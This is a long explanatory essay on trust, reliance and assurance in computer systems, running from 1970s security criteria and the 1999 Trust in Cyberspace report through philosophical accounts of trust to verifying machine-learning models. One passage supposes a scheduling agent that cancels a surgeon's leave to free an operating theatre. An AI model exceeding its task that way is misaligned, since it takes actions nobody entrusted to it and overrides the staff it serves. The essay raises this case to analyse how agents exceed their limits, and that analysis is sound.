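# Trust in computer systems as a question of assurance, from networked software to machine learning

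## How trust in computers became a question of evidence

In computer science, a system is trustworthy if it deserves the dependence people place on it. The study of trustworthiness draws on computer security, the engineering of reliable and safe machines, and the mathematics of proving programs correct. Since the late 1990s, researchers in these fields have mostly treated trust in a computer system as a matter of evidence, asking whether there is good reason to expect the system to behave as required. The same question now arises for systems whose behaviour comes from data instead of a programmer's instructions, but some of the older kinds of evidence are hard to get for these systems.

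*Trust in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 1999) uses the example of a health maintenance organisation, an American body that insures and treats patients. Its network holds medical records that staff must be able to reach at any hour. Its laboratory may run on a computer system that is several decades old and whose maker has gone out of business. Doctors examine distant patients through an ordinary web browser, and surgeons depend on a schedule that must never book two operations in one theatre at the same time. The organisation buys most of its software and has little detailed information about what is inside it. In 1994 it would have been absurd to suggest that a fault in a web browser could kill someone, but this became possible once doctors practised medicine through the browser.

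The staff rely on more than they would guess, including the browser, the database, the operating system under both, the telephone lines, and the technician who installs the updates. What justifies this reliance is a separate question. Years without trouble might justify it, or a supplier's test results might. Sometimes the hospital's only justification is that it has no alternative.

In this report, a *system* means machines, software and the people who use and run them. A *specification* states what the system must and must not do, and a *failure* occurs when the system's behaviour departs from the specification. *Assurance* is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim about the system, and also the work of producing them.

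Designers can make the medical records available around the clock by keeping copies on two servers. Testers then check that a change on one server reaches the other within a set number of seconds, that the software notices when the main server stops, and that the second server takes over promptly. The system can pass all these tests and still leave a doctor without a record if the main server stops while the second is running a backup, or if the second stops just after taking over. As Schneider's committee put it, the list of tests is not equivalent to the requirement. Passing the tests is evidence, though possibly weak, that the records will be available.

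### "Trusted" as a position in the design

Much of the vocabulary came from the military. In the late 1960s American defence officials began to worry about computers that many people, with and without security clearance, shared from remote terminals. In 1972 James P. Anderson's consulting firm proposed that the US Air Force use a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt to reach data against a list of what that user may do. Anderson's report required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that no program be able to bypass it, and that it be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

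The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), which replaced an August 1983 version, was based on this idea. It gave the Department a way to judge products that would hold classified information. Its central concept was the *trusted computing base*, all the hardware and software that together enforce the system's security policy. Designers had to draw the boundary of this base so that everything outside it "need not be trusted to maintain protection".

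A component is "trusted" in this phrase, and belongs to the base, if its failure would break the policy, however badly it is written. Suppose the hospital's policy is that only the staff treating a patient may open that patient's record. The part of the operating system that checks identities is in the base, but a word processor is not, provided that the checks hold whatever the word processor does. Each trusted component is another place where a failure could break the policy, so a designer wants as few of them as possible. The Department expected that in the best designs most components could be completely untrusted. It also used the word in a sense closer to praise, defining a "trusted computer system" in its glossary as one with safeguards sufficient for handling a range of sensitive information.

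The trusted computing base had to be small because the more code it contained, the harder it was to be confident that its checks always worked. When a manufacturer had added security to an existing product, the base spread over nearly the whole system, and evaluators could do little except test it. No test of anything so complex is exhaustive, so the Department of Defense confined these products to its lower grades. It also required a clear record of why the mechanisms should be trusted, so that outsiders could examine the evidence and judge whether it was enough.

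The criteria had a narrow purpose and put particular emphasis on preventing the disclosure of data. A hospital computer that met them might keep every record confidential and still fail during surgery.

### *Trust in Cyberspace*

By the mid-1990s, telephone exchanges, power grids and banks depended on networks of computers. Two American defence agencies asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to study how far such networks deserved to be trusted. Fred B. Schneider of Cornell University chaired the committee, which first met in June 1996. A trustworthy system, its members wrote, "does what is required" despite disruption in its surroundings, mistakes by users and operators, and attacks. It also does nothing beyond what is required. A records system that serves every doctor correctly but also sends copies to a stranger meets every condition except this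 last one.

Schneider's committee had recent examples of each hazard. A programming error at the telephone company AT&T blocked an estimated five million calls over nine hours in January 1990. In July 1997 an operator installed a corrupted database and cut off roughly a million internet sites. Rodents in Silicon Valley chewed through cable insulation, cutting off power and internet access. The Defense Information Systems Agency estimated that military computers might have suffered as many as 250,000 attacks in a year. Its own trial break-ins suggested that staff detected and reported only about one attack in 150, so a low number of reported attacks was poor evidence of safety.

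The members defined trustworthiness in more than one way. Their summary refers to what is required, while their introduction refers to what people expect. These can differ, since patients may expect a level of discretion that no specification mentions. A glossary entry, reproduced by the records-research project InterPARES Trust, defines trustworthiness as "assurance that a system deserves to be trusted". By that definition, a sound system that nobody has examined is not trustworthy. This seems wrong about the system, though a hospital deciding whether to buy it could reasonably treat it that way. It is clearer to use "trustworthiness" for a property of the system and "assurance" for the case for believing that the system has it.

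Until then, separate professional communities had handled security, reliability and safety. Schneider's committee grouped them under one term because improving one can weaken another. Locking everyone out of a set of records keeps them confidential but also makes them unusable. Adding a second server protects against breakdown but gives an intruder another place to attack. Attacks also differ in kind from breakdowns. Engineers who plan for breakdowns often assume that two machines will not fail together for the same reason, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one can exploit it in both at once.

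This was partly a criticism of the 1980s approach. The committee argued that rules about who may read what do not fully account for malicious software and largely ignore attacks that simply stop a service. The rules also have no place for virus scanners and firewalls, which help in practice even though they should in theory be unnecessary. *Trust in Cyberspace*, the trade publication Washington Technology's list of the findings, includes the axioms that the committee offered in place of "absolute security": insecurity exists, it cannot be destroyed, and designers can move it around. The practical advice was to find the weak points and move them to where the likely attackers can do less harm.

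Bought-in software, which engineers call commercial off-the-shelf components, was a particular worry. Its makers had learned their trade on isolated personal computers, where a crash lost one person some work and the licence disclaimed all responsibility. The first product to reach the market had the best chance of dominating it, so firms cut testing short and let customers find the errors. The same products were then used in places like the hospital. A buyer there gets an incomplete specification, discovers some features by experiment, and often cannot get a repair without also accepting new features, which bring new faults. But a component that sells widely may have had more engineering and testing than anything a hospital could afford to commission. Schneider's committee did not settle whether such components make a system more or less trustworthy on balance.

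The members were more hopeful about *formal methods*, mathematical techniques for describing a system and checking what follows from the description. A developer could use them to check that the scheduling program never assigns two operations to one theatre. Engineers at Rockwell had applied such tools to the requirements for a commercial flight guidance system and found 24 errors, many of them significant. The techniques are most useful for finding faults that appear only in situations nobody is likely to test. But they check only the properties that someone specifies. "No security vulnerabilities" has no general mathematical statement, so a developer must work out which properties would amount to it for a given system, and no formal check can show that the list is complete.

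Every method of assurance then available had gaps. Testing can reveal flaws but cannot show that none remain. Proof was practical only for small systems or specific properties. Both assume that designers know how the system should behave, but requirements invariably change during development. Schneider's committee therefore called for better assurance "without any pretense of establishing a certain or a quantifiable level" of assurance.

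If good components are scarce and expensive, designers can try to build a trustworthy system by arranging poor ones well. Fault-tolerant computers already did this with hardware by giving several copies of a part the same job. Copies of a program share its bugs, so software copies would have to differ, and the committee wanted research into how to make them differ usefully. Designers could also monitor systems for attacks and failures, though no detector catches everything. *Stronger than the weakest link*, a 1999 column, repeats the committee's warning that combining components can easily produce a system less trustworthy than its worst component.

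### From a report to a research field

Industry also took up the word. Computer firms had formed an alliance in 1999 to work on trusted hardware. On 15 January 2002, Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates told all its employees in a memo that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012) traces the decision to a run of attacks that included Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You", malicious programs that spread between computers. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) reprints the memo in full. Gates wanted computing to be as available, reliable and secure as electricity, water and the telephone. Developers who had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem were to choose security. This reversed the priorities that Schneider's committee had blamed on the market.

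Gates also hoped that customers would one day never worry about security, which is a different aim from giving them evidence of it. People drink tap water without asking for test results, but inspections and long experience support their trust, whereas Gates conceded that no trustworthy computing platform yet existed. *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) replied that a company has to earn trust.

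Public funding for research grew over the same years. In *Trusted Computing (TC)* (2001), the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of computer science, cited the 1999 volume, repeated its description of trustworthiness as "holistic and multidimensional", and planned to spend $4 million to $6 million in the first year. Its *Cyber Trust* programme followed in 2004 with $30 million and the aim that people should be able to "justifiably rely" on computer systems, which implies a need for evidence. For 2009 and 2010, the foundation's *CISE Cross-Cutting Programs* (2008) set aside up to $45 million a year for trustworthy computing, including methods of evaluating whether systems are trustworthy.

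The current successor, the National Science Foundation's *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, has a planned budget of $60 million a year and lists cybersecurity and artificial intelligence among its five topics. It is narrower than the 1999 idea in one respect, because trust there means confidence in security, privacy and resilience, particularly against malicious intent. The foundation steers applicants who study reliability without considering attackers towards its other programmes.

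### Models, weights and agents

In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) traced this work from the 1999 volume through these programmes and the Gates memo to machine learning. In that field a *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. (Specialists in proof use the same word for a mathematical description of a system.) To build a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant, engineers choose a general formula rather than writing rules for telling them apart. The formula contains a great many adjustable numbers, the *weights*, which start out more or less random. During *training*, the computer puts a photograph through the formula, compares the result with the diagnosis on file, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this many times over many photographs. After training, the engineers usually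 keep the weights fixed while the hospital uses the model.

The model is meant for new patients, so the engineers keep some photographs out of training and use them to estimate how well it will do. Reading the program is little help, because no line in it states what counts as malignant. Wing likened a deep neural network, a common kind of formula with many layers of simple arithmetic, to a structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. In one experiment Wing cited, researchers added noise to an image of a benign lesion, and a model classified it as malignant.

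A *language model* predicts text. During training, it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing, and the computer adjusts the model's weights when the prediction is wrong. To produce an answer, the model predicts one piece, the computer adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings so that its output follows instructions.

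An *agent* is a model, now usually a language model, that other software connects to tools and runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal, looks in its output for a request, such as one to fetch Thursday's operating list, carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and runs the model again until the task is finished. A hospital might use an agent to rebook operations when a surgeon falls ill. The staff would then rely on the model's weights, the loop around them, and whatever permissions the agent has over the schedule. The rule against booking two operations in one theatre at the same time could be part of the scheduling software, where an engineer can check it, or exist only as an English sentence in the agent's instructions.

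## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A hospital relies on a system when its actions will turn out badly if the system does not behave as expected. It relies on its records database, the people who maintain it, and the agent that rebooks operations. Whether it also *trusts* them depends on the definition of trust, and engineers, security specialists and philosophers have given conflicting ones. Some of the conflict is only about words, but the definitions also lead to different views of what evidence the hospital should ask for and whom that evidence should be about.

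Each definition can be applied to the same case, the model that sorts photographs of skin lesions. Suppose its answer matches the laboratory's on 960 of 1,000 photographs kept out of training, and the hospital's dermatologists do slightly worse. Nobody, including the engineers who trained the model, knows which features of a photograph its answers depend on.

### Trust as accepted dependence

Reliability specialists and security specialists long used separate vocabularies. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out a common one, after discussions that began in 1980. They defined *dependability* as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it.

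This definition requires a justification but does not specify how much is enough. Since most systems fail sometimes, Avižienis and colleagues also give an alternative definition that allows for some failures. By this definition, a system is dependable if it can keep its failures from being "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". Later in the same paper the wording is "more frequent or more severe", which is stricter. A records system that destroyed one patient's file every ten years might fail too severely but not too often, so it would be dependable under the first wording but not the second. The stricter wording is presumably intended, since the introduction also has "too frequent or too severe".

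Somebody has to decide what is acceptable. For each relevant attribute, the specification should state how often and how badly the system may fail, for which kinds of fault and in what environment. The attributes are availability, reliability, safety, integrity (no improper alterations), maintainability and, for security, confidentiality. A hospital might tolerate an hour a month without its archive but not an hour in which strangers can read it. Under the 2004 definitions, a service also fails when it complies with its specification but the specification described the system's function badly. A scheduling program that correctly follows a badly chosen rule in its specification has failed in this sense, although comparing the program with the specification would not reveal the failure.

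The *dependence* of system A on system B is the extent to which B's dependability affects, or would affect, A's. It can range from none to total. *Trust* is "accepted dependence". People and organisations count as systems, so a hospital can trust both a database and the company that supplies it.

Acceptance is only a judgement, by A or on A's behalf, that the level of dependence is acceptable, and it may be explicit, implicit, unthinking or even unwilling. A writer on the security site Shostack + Friends Blog (2007) claimed to trust Bill Gates and other makers of operating systems, but only because there was no alternative. To the extent that A trusts B, A need not provide any means of tolerating B's failures, so an observer can measure trust by the precautions that are missing. Whatever the staff would say in a survey, a ward that prints Thursday's operating list on Wednesday night trusts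 the scheduling system less than a ward that does not.

By this measure, the hospital trusts the lesion model if it sends patients home based on the output alone, and trusts it less if a dermatologist also examines every lesion. The definitions do not require anyone to know why the model is accurate. The hospital can justify its dependence by showing that errors are rare enough and mild enough. The 1,000 photographs are direct evidence of how rare errors are, but an accuracy figure does not show how severe they are, since 40 errors could be 40 needless biopsies or 40 missed cancers.

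### Trusted and trustworthy

A component is trusted if others depend on it and trustworthy if it deserves that dependence. These are separate properties, so all four combinations occur. For example, a scheduling program is both trusted and trustworthy if surgeons depend on it and it never books two operations in one theatre at once.

The phone app AN0M was trusted without being trustworthy. Schneier (2021), in *FBI/AFP-Run Encrypted Phone*, described how American and Australian police owned and ran this encrypted messaging service for three years while organised criminals around the world used it. The criminals relied on it for secrecy, but the police could read everything, and the operation led to 800 arrests. The app did exactly what the police required, so anyone who calls a system trustworthy needs to state whose requirements it meets.

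A component can also be trustworthy without being trusted. The hospital's word processor may be trustworthy even though it lies outside the trusted computing base. A small program from an unknown website may be neither trusted nor trustworthy. It might be malicious, but nobody's security depends on it because it is confined and cannot reach the rest of the computer.

Specialists agree fairly well on what "trusted" means and less well on what "trustworthy" means. According to Gollmann's *Why Trust is Bad for Security* (2006), security specialists in the 1980s called a component trustworthy if there was evidence that it would not fail. In 2008, the security engineer Ross Anderson defined a trustworthy component as "one that won't fail" (quoted in Degli-Esposti and Arroyo, *Trustworthy humans and machines*). The 2004 alternative definition of dependability is more lenient because it allows failures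 up to an acceptable level. Avižienis and colleagues nevertheless considered the goals of dependability essentially equivalent to those of trustworthiness as Schneider's committee had defined it.

Under Anderson's wording, the lesion model is not trustworthy, because it fails 40 times in 1,000. Under the 2004 test, it may be trustworthy if the hospital can accept those failures. Under the 1980s usage, the answer would depend on the evidence, which is better called assurance.

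Bradbury, Prince and colleagues (2022), in *Attributes and Dimensions of Trust in Secure Systems*, drew up a similar table of four combinations but defined both words differently. In their scheme, both describe an assessor's judgement of the system. "Trusted" reflects how far the assessor expects the system to do what it should, and "trustworthy" reflects how certain the assessor is of that expectation. They compared the two to the mean and variance of a statistical distribution. A bus that is predictably late is therefore distrusted but trustworthy. Taken literally, their definition makes a system trustworthy when uncertainty is high, but their examples show that they meant the opposite. The scheme usefully separates an estimate from confidence in it, though hardly anyone else would call the late bus trustworthy.

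### Complaints about the word

Gollmann thought that the word "trust" was causing trouble. In the original usage, trusted components are the ones that "can hurt you". Later projects kept the word but gave it a positive tone. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, defined its "roots of trust" as components that must behave as expected because nobody could detect their misbehaviour, and then described the whole machine in terms of trustworthiness. "Trust management" meant a decentralised way of controlling access to data, and "trusted code" meant code with many privileges.

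Such terms can also suggest the wrong reason for a rule. When two companies collaborate on a project, each gives the other's staff access to the project's files and nothing else. Gollmann pointed out that someone might see this restriction as a sign of distrust, when it only reflects what the work requires. Careful definitions can prevent such mistakes among specialists, but the general public will understand "trusted" in its ordinary sense, so a precise technical definition may mislead them. Gollmann regarded the word as a placeholder that researchers should eventually replace with more exact terms.

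Singer and Bishop (2020), in *Trust-Based Security; Or, Trust Considered Harmful*, agreed that people wrongly treat trust as something good, but they kept the word. In their definition, Anna trusts Bill if she relies on him and "cannot (or chooses not to) monitor or control" whether and how he meets her expectations. They suggested reading "trust" as "rely upon, and hence are vulnerable to attacks from". An analyst should list every such relationship in an organisation, decide which are acceptable, and use checks and controls to reduce the rest. The organisation then has to trust those controls. Antivirus software, for example, moves trust from other programs to itself.

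A standard example is an attack that the computer scientist Ken Thompson built. A compiler is a program that turns the source code programmers write into a form the machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password that let in anyone who knew it. He then altered it again so that whenever it compiled its own source code, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Finally, he restored the compiler's original source code. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, and recompiling either would reproduce the fault. Every programmer on the system trusted the compiler, mostly without thinking about it.

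Singer and Bishop reviewed eight widely used frameworks and sets of rules for assessing security risks and found that only the American federal government's discussed trust relationships at any length. Even that discussion was in a document that organisations did not have to read in order to comply. Singer and Bishop's method can help against attacks that nobody has foreseen. An analyst who notes that a hospital trusts everyone able to change its records might recommend archive copies that nobody can alter. These copies would limit the damage from ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, even if the analyst had never heard of such attacks.

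Singer and Bishop's broader claim, that vulnerabilities stem from trust, is partly true by definition, since they count any unchecked assumption as trust. In Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, a server accepted the sender's statement of how long a message was and sent back that much of its memory, which could include private keys. Finding this misplaced trust beforehand would have required someone to read that piece of code closely, though it is easy to identify afterwards. They also argued that listing trust relationships takes less technical skill than finding flaws, but it is doubtful that this is always true.

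Security specialists could replace many uses of the word "trust" without losing any meaning. For example, "privileged code" is clearer than "trusted code". They would still need one term for the programs, suppliers and administrators whose failure could harm the hospital, because without one these tend to be listed separately or not at all. "Reliance" would probably work, and Singer and Bishop themselves called "reliance relationships" the more proper phrase.

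By their definition, the hospital may also trust the lesion model more for some answers than for others, a difference that an accuracy figure hides. Suppose the hospital takes a biopsy whenever the model classifies a lesion as malignant. The laboratory then checks every positive answer and soon finds the false alarms. Nobody checks the negative answers, so almost all of the hospital's trust in the model concerns the lesions it classifies as benign, where an error could kill someone.

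### Trust and good will

Philosophers have often held that trust requires more than unmonitored reliance. Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), considered a shop where someone had deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers might keep buying there because they had no choice, or because they expected the new security guards to deter the poisoner. They would be relying on other people without trusting them. For Baier, trust is reliance on someone's good will, which involves "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will.

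The difference between trust and reliance shows when things go wrong. The philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them, whereas a friend who repeats a secret betrays the person who confided it.

Baier's subject was trust between people. Applied to machines, the definition gives a short argument:

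1. To trust something is to accept being vulnerable to its will, while expecting no ill will from it.
2. A machine has no will towards anyone, good or ill.
3. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would dispute the second for a scheduling program or a lesion model. The argument therefore depends mainly on the first, which is a claim about what trust is. Avižienis and colleagues would reject it, since for them one computer can trust another. Baier's definition differs from theirs only in its reference to good will. Both treat trust as accepting exposure to harm, and neither requires a deliberate decision. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explained that her definition was a first approximation, and that acceptance need not be a voluntary act like accepting an offer of marriage. It also need not involve picturing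 a betrayal.

In Baier's fuller account, to trust someone is to leave something one values in their care, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well, because nobody entrusted the decor to him. This account is closer to how people talk about agents. An agent that freed an operating theatre by cancelling a surgeon's leave would exceed its task in much the same way. It would also break the 1999 committee's condition that a trustworthy system does nothing beyond what is required. But the similarity is in exceeding the limits of a task, and it gives no reason to think that the agent cares about anyone.

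On Baier's account, people rely on the lesion model as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks. If the model misses a patient's cancer, it has not betrayed her, though a dermatologist who knew that nobody had tested it on skin like hers may have. Kant's neighbours still had reason to ask how regular his habits were. Likewise, the hospital needs just as much evidence about the model if its attitude is reliance rather than trust.

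### Whether guarantees leave room for trust

Nissenbaum, in *Can Trust be Secured Online?* (1999), doubted that security technology produces trust. Security experts and promoters of online commerce expected people to trust the internet once it had good enough access controls, reliable ways of identifying users, and surveillance. Nissenbaum replied that trust always involves vulnerability. If someone is certain not to harm us, perhaps because they are coerced, we accept no vulnerability and so are not trusting them. For example, a person near a violent psychopath in shackles feels "not trust, but – at best – safety".

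This argument is partly about the concept of trust and partly about how people come to trust one another. To learn whether someone is trustworthy, we have to give them a chance to let us down and see that they do not take it, and full security removes that chance. Nissenbaum also cited Roderick Kramer's review of workplace research, which reported that surveillance can weaken people's own motivation to behave well and may even provoke the conduct it is supposed to prevent.

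She added that security measures protect against outsiders, such as hackers and swindlers. They do little about respectable companies that use their legitimate access to track people or collect their personal details, so even a site perfectly protected against intruders could give its visitors good reason to be suspicious.

For "pragmatic" reasons, Nissenbaum explicitly left out trust in the hardware and software themselves. She thought such trust deserved separate but equal treatment. She considered only trustees to whom people ascribe intentions or interests, including organisations. Her essay therefore does not show that nobody can trust a machine. The findings on surveillance do not apply to a database, because it has no motivation that an audit log could weaken, but they may well apply to the administrators whose actions the log records.

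About two decades before Nissenbaum, the jurist Richard Posner had taken a less romantic view of trust. She quoted his remark that it is "merely an imperfect substitute for information", which comes from *The Right of Privacy* (Posner, 1978), a lecture on the economics of privacy. A shorter version, *An Economic Theory of Privacy*, argues that people often conceal facts about themselves in order to mislead, and that those who deal with them have a legitimate interest in discovering those facts. If trust only substitutes for missing information, nobody should regret losing it when the information becomes available.

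Nissenbaum answered mainly that a perfectly secure internet would restrict whom people could meet and what they could do there, and would subject them to more surveillance. This shows that getting the missing information can mean giving up freedom and privacy, but it does not refute Posner's principle. The principle does seem wrong for friendships, because many people value being trusted for its own sake.

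For machines, Posner seems close to right. No hospital wants to trust its lesion model for the sake of the relationship, and it would gladly exchange that trust for a complete list of the lesions the model gets wrong, but nobody can supply one. Assurance reduces what the hospital must accept without evidence and shifts some of its trust from the model to others, such as whoever chose the 1,000 photographs. Guarantees never make trust redundant because they are never complete.

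### Whether anyone can trust AI

The dispute revived when governments adopted "trustworthy AI" as a goal. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) objected to the position of the European Commission's High-level Expert Group, an advisory body, that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan compared AI with three accounts of trust. Affective accounts require the trustee to have emotions, and normative accounts require that others can hold it responsible. AI meets neither condition. It meets all the requirements of the rational account, but Ryan concluded that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

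That last step is open to question. AI passes the rational account's test, and Ryan excludes it by rejecting that test. A supporter of the account could as easily conclude that people can trust AI in one established sense. Ryan's practical objection does not depend on this step. He argues that calling AI trustworthy encourages people to think of it as human and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it. Whatever a hospital means by trust, it can guard against this by naming the people who must answer for the lesion model's errors.

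*Limits of Trust in Medical AI* makes the same distinction in medicine, arguing that AI systems can be reliable, and that patients and doctors can rely on them but cannot trust them. It raises a concern about what happens to trust between patients and doctors if patients have to rely on AI for decisions about their care. A dermatologist who follows the lesion model cannot explain its answer to the patient, but she can be honest about that and about how often the model has been wrong.

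Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, took the opposite course and defined a kind of trust that AI could earn. They started from trust between people but replaced good will with a *contract*, meaning any explicitly stated behaviour that a user expects from the model. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person trusts the model to the contract if they believe it can do this and accept being vulnerable to its actions, so there is no trust if the person sees no risk. There may be several contracts. A hospital might expect the lesion model to be accurate, to work equally well on dark and light skin, and to keep the photographs private, and it would need different evidence for each.

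Jacovi and colleagues kept one link to the philosophical debate by confining their account of trust to machines to which the user attributes intent. They allowed that trust in other automation can count as reliance. A patient who thinks of the lesion model as a doctor could then trust it, while the engineer who trained it could rely on it. This distinction hardly matters for assurance, because the contract and the evidence for it would be the same in both cases.

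They called trust *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether a change in the model's ability to keep the contract would change the user's trust. Suppose doctors trust the lesion model because its screen looks professional. Making the model worse would not affect their confidence, so their trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. Researchers could check whether trust is warranted by measuring it, secretly making the model worse or replacing it with one that is always right, and measuring trust again.

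The definition is vague about timing. Suppose a hospital bought the lesion model because of its test results and would not have bought a worse one. Its trust was warranted on the day of purchase. If the hospital then stopped checking and the model began to do worse with a new camera, the hospital's confidence would stay the same. The model's earlier performance would still be the cause of that trust, but the trust would no longer depend on how well the model works now. To keep its trust warranted, the hospital has to keep comparing the model's answers with later diagnoses.

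Jacovi and colleagues described two routes to warranted trust. *Intrinsic* trust comes from understanding how a model reaches its answers and finding that this agrees with one's own idea of good reasoning, as with a doctor who cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from observed behaviour, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. Because nobody knows how the lesion model reaches its answers, trust in it can only be extrinsic, and is warranted only as far as the evaluation is sound. The photographs must resemble those of the patients on whom the model will be used, the laboratory's diagnoses must be correct, and the score must measure what was promised in the contract.

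They also gave "trust that the model is correct" an unusually demanding meaning. They imagined a model that does no better than guessing overall but is right more often for some groups of people than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets the user judge when to believe the answer, even though overall accuracy stays the same. On this view, trusting that a model is correct means knowing what separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The lesion model's 96 per cent falls short of this because a dermatologist can learn from it how often the model is right, but not whether it is right about the lesion in front of her.

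The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) rejects the idea that only something with a will can be trusted. For Nguyen, to trust something is to rely on it without continuing to ask whether it is reliable, as a climber relies on a rope. A dermatologist trusts the lesion model once she uses its answers in her diagnosis without questioning them, and stops trusting it when she starts to question each one. This is close to Singer and Bishop's unmonitored reliance, but it concerns a state of mind. She might stop questioning a model that the hospital's technicians monitor every day, and their monitoring could justify her trust.

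### What the answer changes for assurance

Much of the technical work is the same under every definition of trust. A proof that the scheduling program never assigns two operations to one theatre at the same time is equally good whether the surgeons trust the program or merely rely on it. The definition affects what else the hospital needs to examine.

If trust requires good will, the hospital must also consider the people responsible for the machine. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo drew this conclusion for security engineering. They compared dependability to applying a policy and trustworthiness to writing one, and wanted mechanisms to ensure that those who design and run systems are competent, honest and benevolent towards the people who depend on them. A records system that correctly enforced a rule letting the supplier sell patients' details would pass tests against its specification.

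The lesion model involves a choice of this sort. Its makers can usually set it to flag more lesions, which catches more cancers but causes more needless biopsies, or to flag fewer. Accuracy figures do not show whether they chose the setting to benefit patients or to keep the hospital's laboratory costs down. To find out, the hospital needs evidence about the makers' decisions and interests, and a different kind of assessor from the one who counts errors.

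The definitions also disagree about whether an unexplained model can be good enough. Under the 2004 definitions it can, if its failures are rare and mild enough for the intended use. Jacovi and colleagues' account also permits it when the contract is about average accuracy, but not when the contract promises to show which answers are right. A hospital that uses the model to decide which patients a dermatologist should see first might need only average accuracy. If it wants to send patients home without an appointment, it has much more reason to find out what the answers depend on. Until it knows, it could have a dermatologist re-examine a random sample of the lesions the model classifies as benign.

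## What changes when behaviour is learned from data

Most of the methods that Schneider's committee surveyed in 1999 were developed for programs whose rules people had written. Two decades later, Wing asked how much of that work would carry over to machine learning.

By then, in Wing's account, "trustworthy" had come to stand for six overlapping properties. A computing system should be reliable (do the right thing), safe (do no harm), secure (resist attack), private (protect people's identities and data), available (run when someone needs it) and usable (be easy to use). For AI, she added accuracy on data the model has not seen, robustness (how little the output shifts when the input changes), fairness, accountability, transparency to an outside observer, explanations that people can understand, and ethical data collection and ethical use of the results. She left room for other properties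 "yet to be identified".

Some of these properties conflict. A buyer may have to give up some accuracy to get a fairer model, and some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other. A hospital might want a "malignant" answer from the lesion model to be right equally often in two groups of patients. It might also want the model to miss the same share of cancers in both groups, and to raise false alarms about the same share of healthy patients. If cancer is more common in one group, a model that catches some cancers and raises some false alarms cannot meet all three requirements.

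### From an environment to a data set

Specialists in proof write M ⊨ P for "M satisfies P". M is a program, or a mathematical description of a system, and P is a property stated in logic. Suppose M is the program in a self-driving car that brakes when it receives the message "stop sign, 40 metres ahead", and P is that the car always stops before the line. No program can guarantee this on sheet ice. Specialists therefore often add a description of the surroundings, E, and write:

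E, M ⊨ P

This means M satisfies P in any environment that fits the description E. E might include the assumptions that the road is dry, the brakes work and the distance in the message is correct. A proof covers only the cases that E allows.

The message comes from another part of the car, a classifier that takes a photograph from the camera and returns the name of a road sign. For a trained model like this, Wing proposed a different formula:

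D, M ⊨ P

M is now the classifier, including its weights. P is a property such as accuracy, robustness or fairness. D is the data, including the photographs engineers have for training and testing and those the car has yet to take on the road.

P usually changes its form as well. The braking program must work for every input that E allows, but nobody can expect the classifier to name the sign in every photograph, since some will show little but fog. An accuracy requirement is therefore a statement about probability:

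Pr[M(x) = y] ≥ 0.999, for (x, y) drawn from D

Here M is the classifier, x is a photograph and y is the sign it shows. Robustness can still require that M(x + δ) = M(x) for every change δ below some limit. This does not guarantee that M(x) = y, because a classifier that always answers "stop" also meets the requirement. A limit on the size of δ may also leave out the changes that matter. Wing thought it more interesting to cover changes that make sense for the task, such as rotating or darkening the picture. In one experiment she cited, graffiti on a stop sign fooled a classifier.

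The classifier has to work only on the kinds of photograph collections that real roads produce, so someone has to describe those. Wing noticed that this is circular, because the description is likely to rest on the same assumptions the engineers made when they built the model. If they forgot about snow both times, the proof will succeed and the car will miss signs in winter. She suggested checking the description with separate statistical methods, or starting with a description small enough for a person to inspect and refining it from there. Both would help, but a statistical check compares the description with photographs that somebody has collected, so it will not reveal the gap if none were taken in snow.

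An engineer can also get E wrong, for example by assuming that the road is dry, but that assumption is a short statement that a colleague can question. Nobody has a formula for everything a car's camera will see. D also helped to produce M, so different training photographs would have produced a different classifier, whereas the braking program stays the same whatever the weather.

### Behaviour that nobody can fully specify

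Engineers train a sign classifier because they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign. The labels on the training photographs stand in for a specification. Schneider's committee warned that a list of tests is not equivalent to a requirement, but engineers often have only a list of tests for the classifier's main task.

Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) report in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* that most conventional ways of defining requirements assume the requirements are fixed, and that engineers can state them completely and precisely before the system goes into operation. Standards exist for correct conduct on the road, but Chance and colleagues found that standards for the ethical side of driving decisions were missing or only just emerging. Wing doubted that anyone would ever formally define some properties, including transparency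 and ethics, and concluded that people will be able to verify AI only as far as they can formalise what they want.

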